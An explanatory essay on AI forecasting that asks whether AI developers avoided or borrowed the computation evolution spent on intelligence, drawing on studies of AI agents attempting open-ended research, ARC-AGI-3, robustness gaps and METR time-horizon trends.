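AI systems do best on tasks with a clear test of success. Redwood Research reports that they can now often complete very large programming tasks when success can be verified easily and with few resources, especially if the work doesn't need new ideas. A system that can run a test after every change can find its own mistakes, so it doesn't have to get everything right the first time.

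Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked at work that is harder to check. They gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

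Two papers are a small sample, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way. Conferences also reject most of the papers that human researchers submit. But the agents struggled with research rather than programming, which suggests that a system can work for hours without human help and still lack the judgment to produce a worthwhile result.

Running a company needs the same kind of judgment, over a longer time and with slower feedback. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes the fact that AI still struggles to run a business among its main evidence, alongside rapidly growing revenue and a mathematical breakthrough at OpenAI. It also discusses four reasons why long timelines remain possible.

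### Did developers skip the cost?

The simplest interpretation is that engineers found a method that needs far less computation than evolution used. The arithmetic supports this for everything AI systems can already do. Writing large programs or learning the rules of an unfamiliar game doesn't take anything close to 10^38 FLOP of new computation. Yudkowsky might object to calling this a shortcut, since he thinks evolution's total was never relevant to engineers.

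It's less clear that developers can skip the computation evolution spent on the abilities AI still lacks. As Erdil expected, AI has so far made its most impressive progress on skills too recent for evolution to have optimised heavily, such as mathematics and programming. Developers may therefore have skipped only the small part of evolution's computation that went into those skills, and the rest could be harder to skip.

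Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also criticised GPT-3, doubts that today's systems have reached general intelligence, and in September 2026 he disputed the claim that Astra had, according to the newspaper *Expansión*. Karnofsky is unimpressed by such critics' record because he thinks they haven't identified "true" reasoning well enough to predict which tasks AI will fail. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that current systems are general. Rejected research papers and failing businesses are better evidence for Marcus's view, because people can observe those failures without agreeing on a definition of understanding.

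### Or did they borrow it?

Developers may instead have used the results of evolution's computation by training on human writing. The learning that produced that text may have taken up to 10^33 FLOP, two million times the training compute of Grok 4. Adding the evolution of the writers' brains makes the total at least as large as Cotra's.

Karpathy's description of pretraining as "crappy evolution" and Sutton's complaint that language models only imitate people both fit this view. The pattern of failures is also what you'd expect if models borrow their abilities from human writing. Researchers' papers leave out most of the ideas they dropped after a week, and managers rarely record why they turned down a deal. A model trained on this writing could easily learn to write a competent paper without learning which questions are worth asking.

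ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence that the models aren't just repeating what people wrote. No document explains the rules of the hidden games, so a model has to discover them by acting and observing the results. But people designed the games, and a model that has read about locks, keys and mazes has a large advantage over one that starts with no knowledge. Go programs reached superhuman strength without learning from human games, which shows that a system doesn't always need human examples, though their skill was narrow and had serious blind spots.

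A better test would be to train a system in a simulated world with about as much computation as Grok 4 but no human writing, then give it unfamiliar tasks. If it did as well as a language model, developers would have avoided repeating evolution's computation. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the simulated world might have offered too little to learn. No developer has yet produced a general system this way.

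For a forecaster, the difference matters mainly on tasks that human writing doesn't cover. A developer who wants a model that programs better can train it on existing text, then on problems with automatic tests. If she wants a system that discovers things that no one knows and that are hard to check, she may have nothing existing to draw on.

### Is robustness the expensive part?

It's also possible that generality turned out to take little computation but robustness takes a lot. Image classifiers and Go programs remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks, driverless cars needed years more experience after they could drive well on average, and Opus 4.5 could often finish tasks ten times as long as the ones it finished reliably. Sutskever has also remarked that models make mistakes a teenager wouldn't.

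Some failures, however, look more like a gap in generality than a lack of robustness. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the programming but couldn't produce research that the original authors would accept, and neither an unusual event nor an opponent caused the failure. Running a business may be another example, although rare events such as a supplier's bankruptcy would also test robustness.

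Reliability is also improving quickly. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) found that METR's 80 percent horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, it slightly more than doubles every 4.2 months. Lengthening the 80 percent horizon from half an hour to a working month takes between eight and nine doublings, which would then require about 1,000 times as much effective compute. Starting from Grok 4's training run, that is about 5 × 10^29 FLOP with 2025 methods, more than eight orders of magnitude below the 10^38 of the lower-limit reading.

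That calculation extends a short trend a long way, and METR's tasks are easier to score than most work. It also goes only as far as an 80 percent success rate. At that rate, a person who drives to work would have an accident every week. Nobody has measured how much more computation it takes to go from one failure in five to one in a million.
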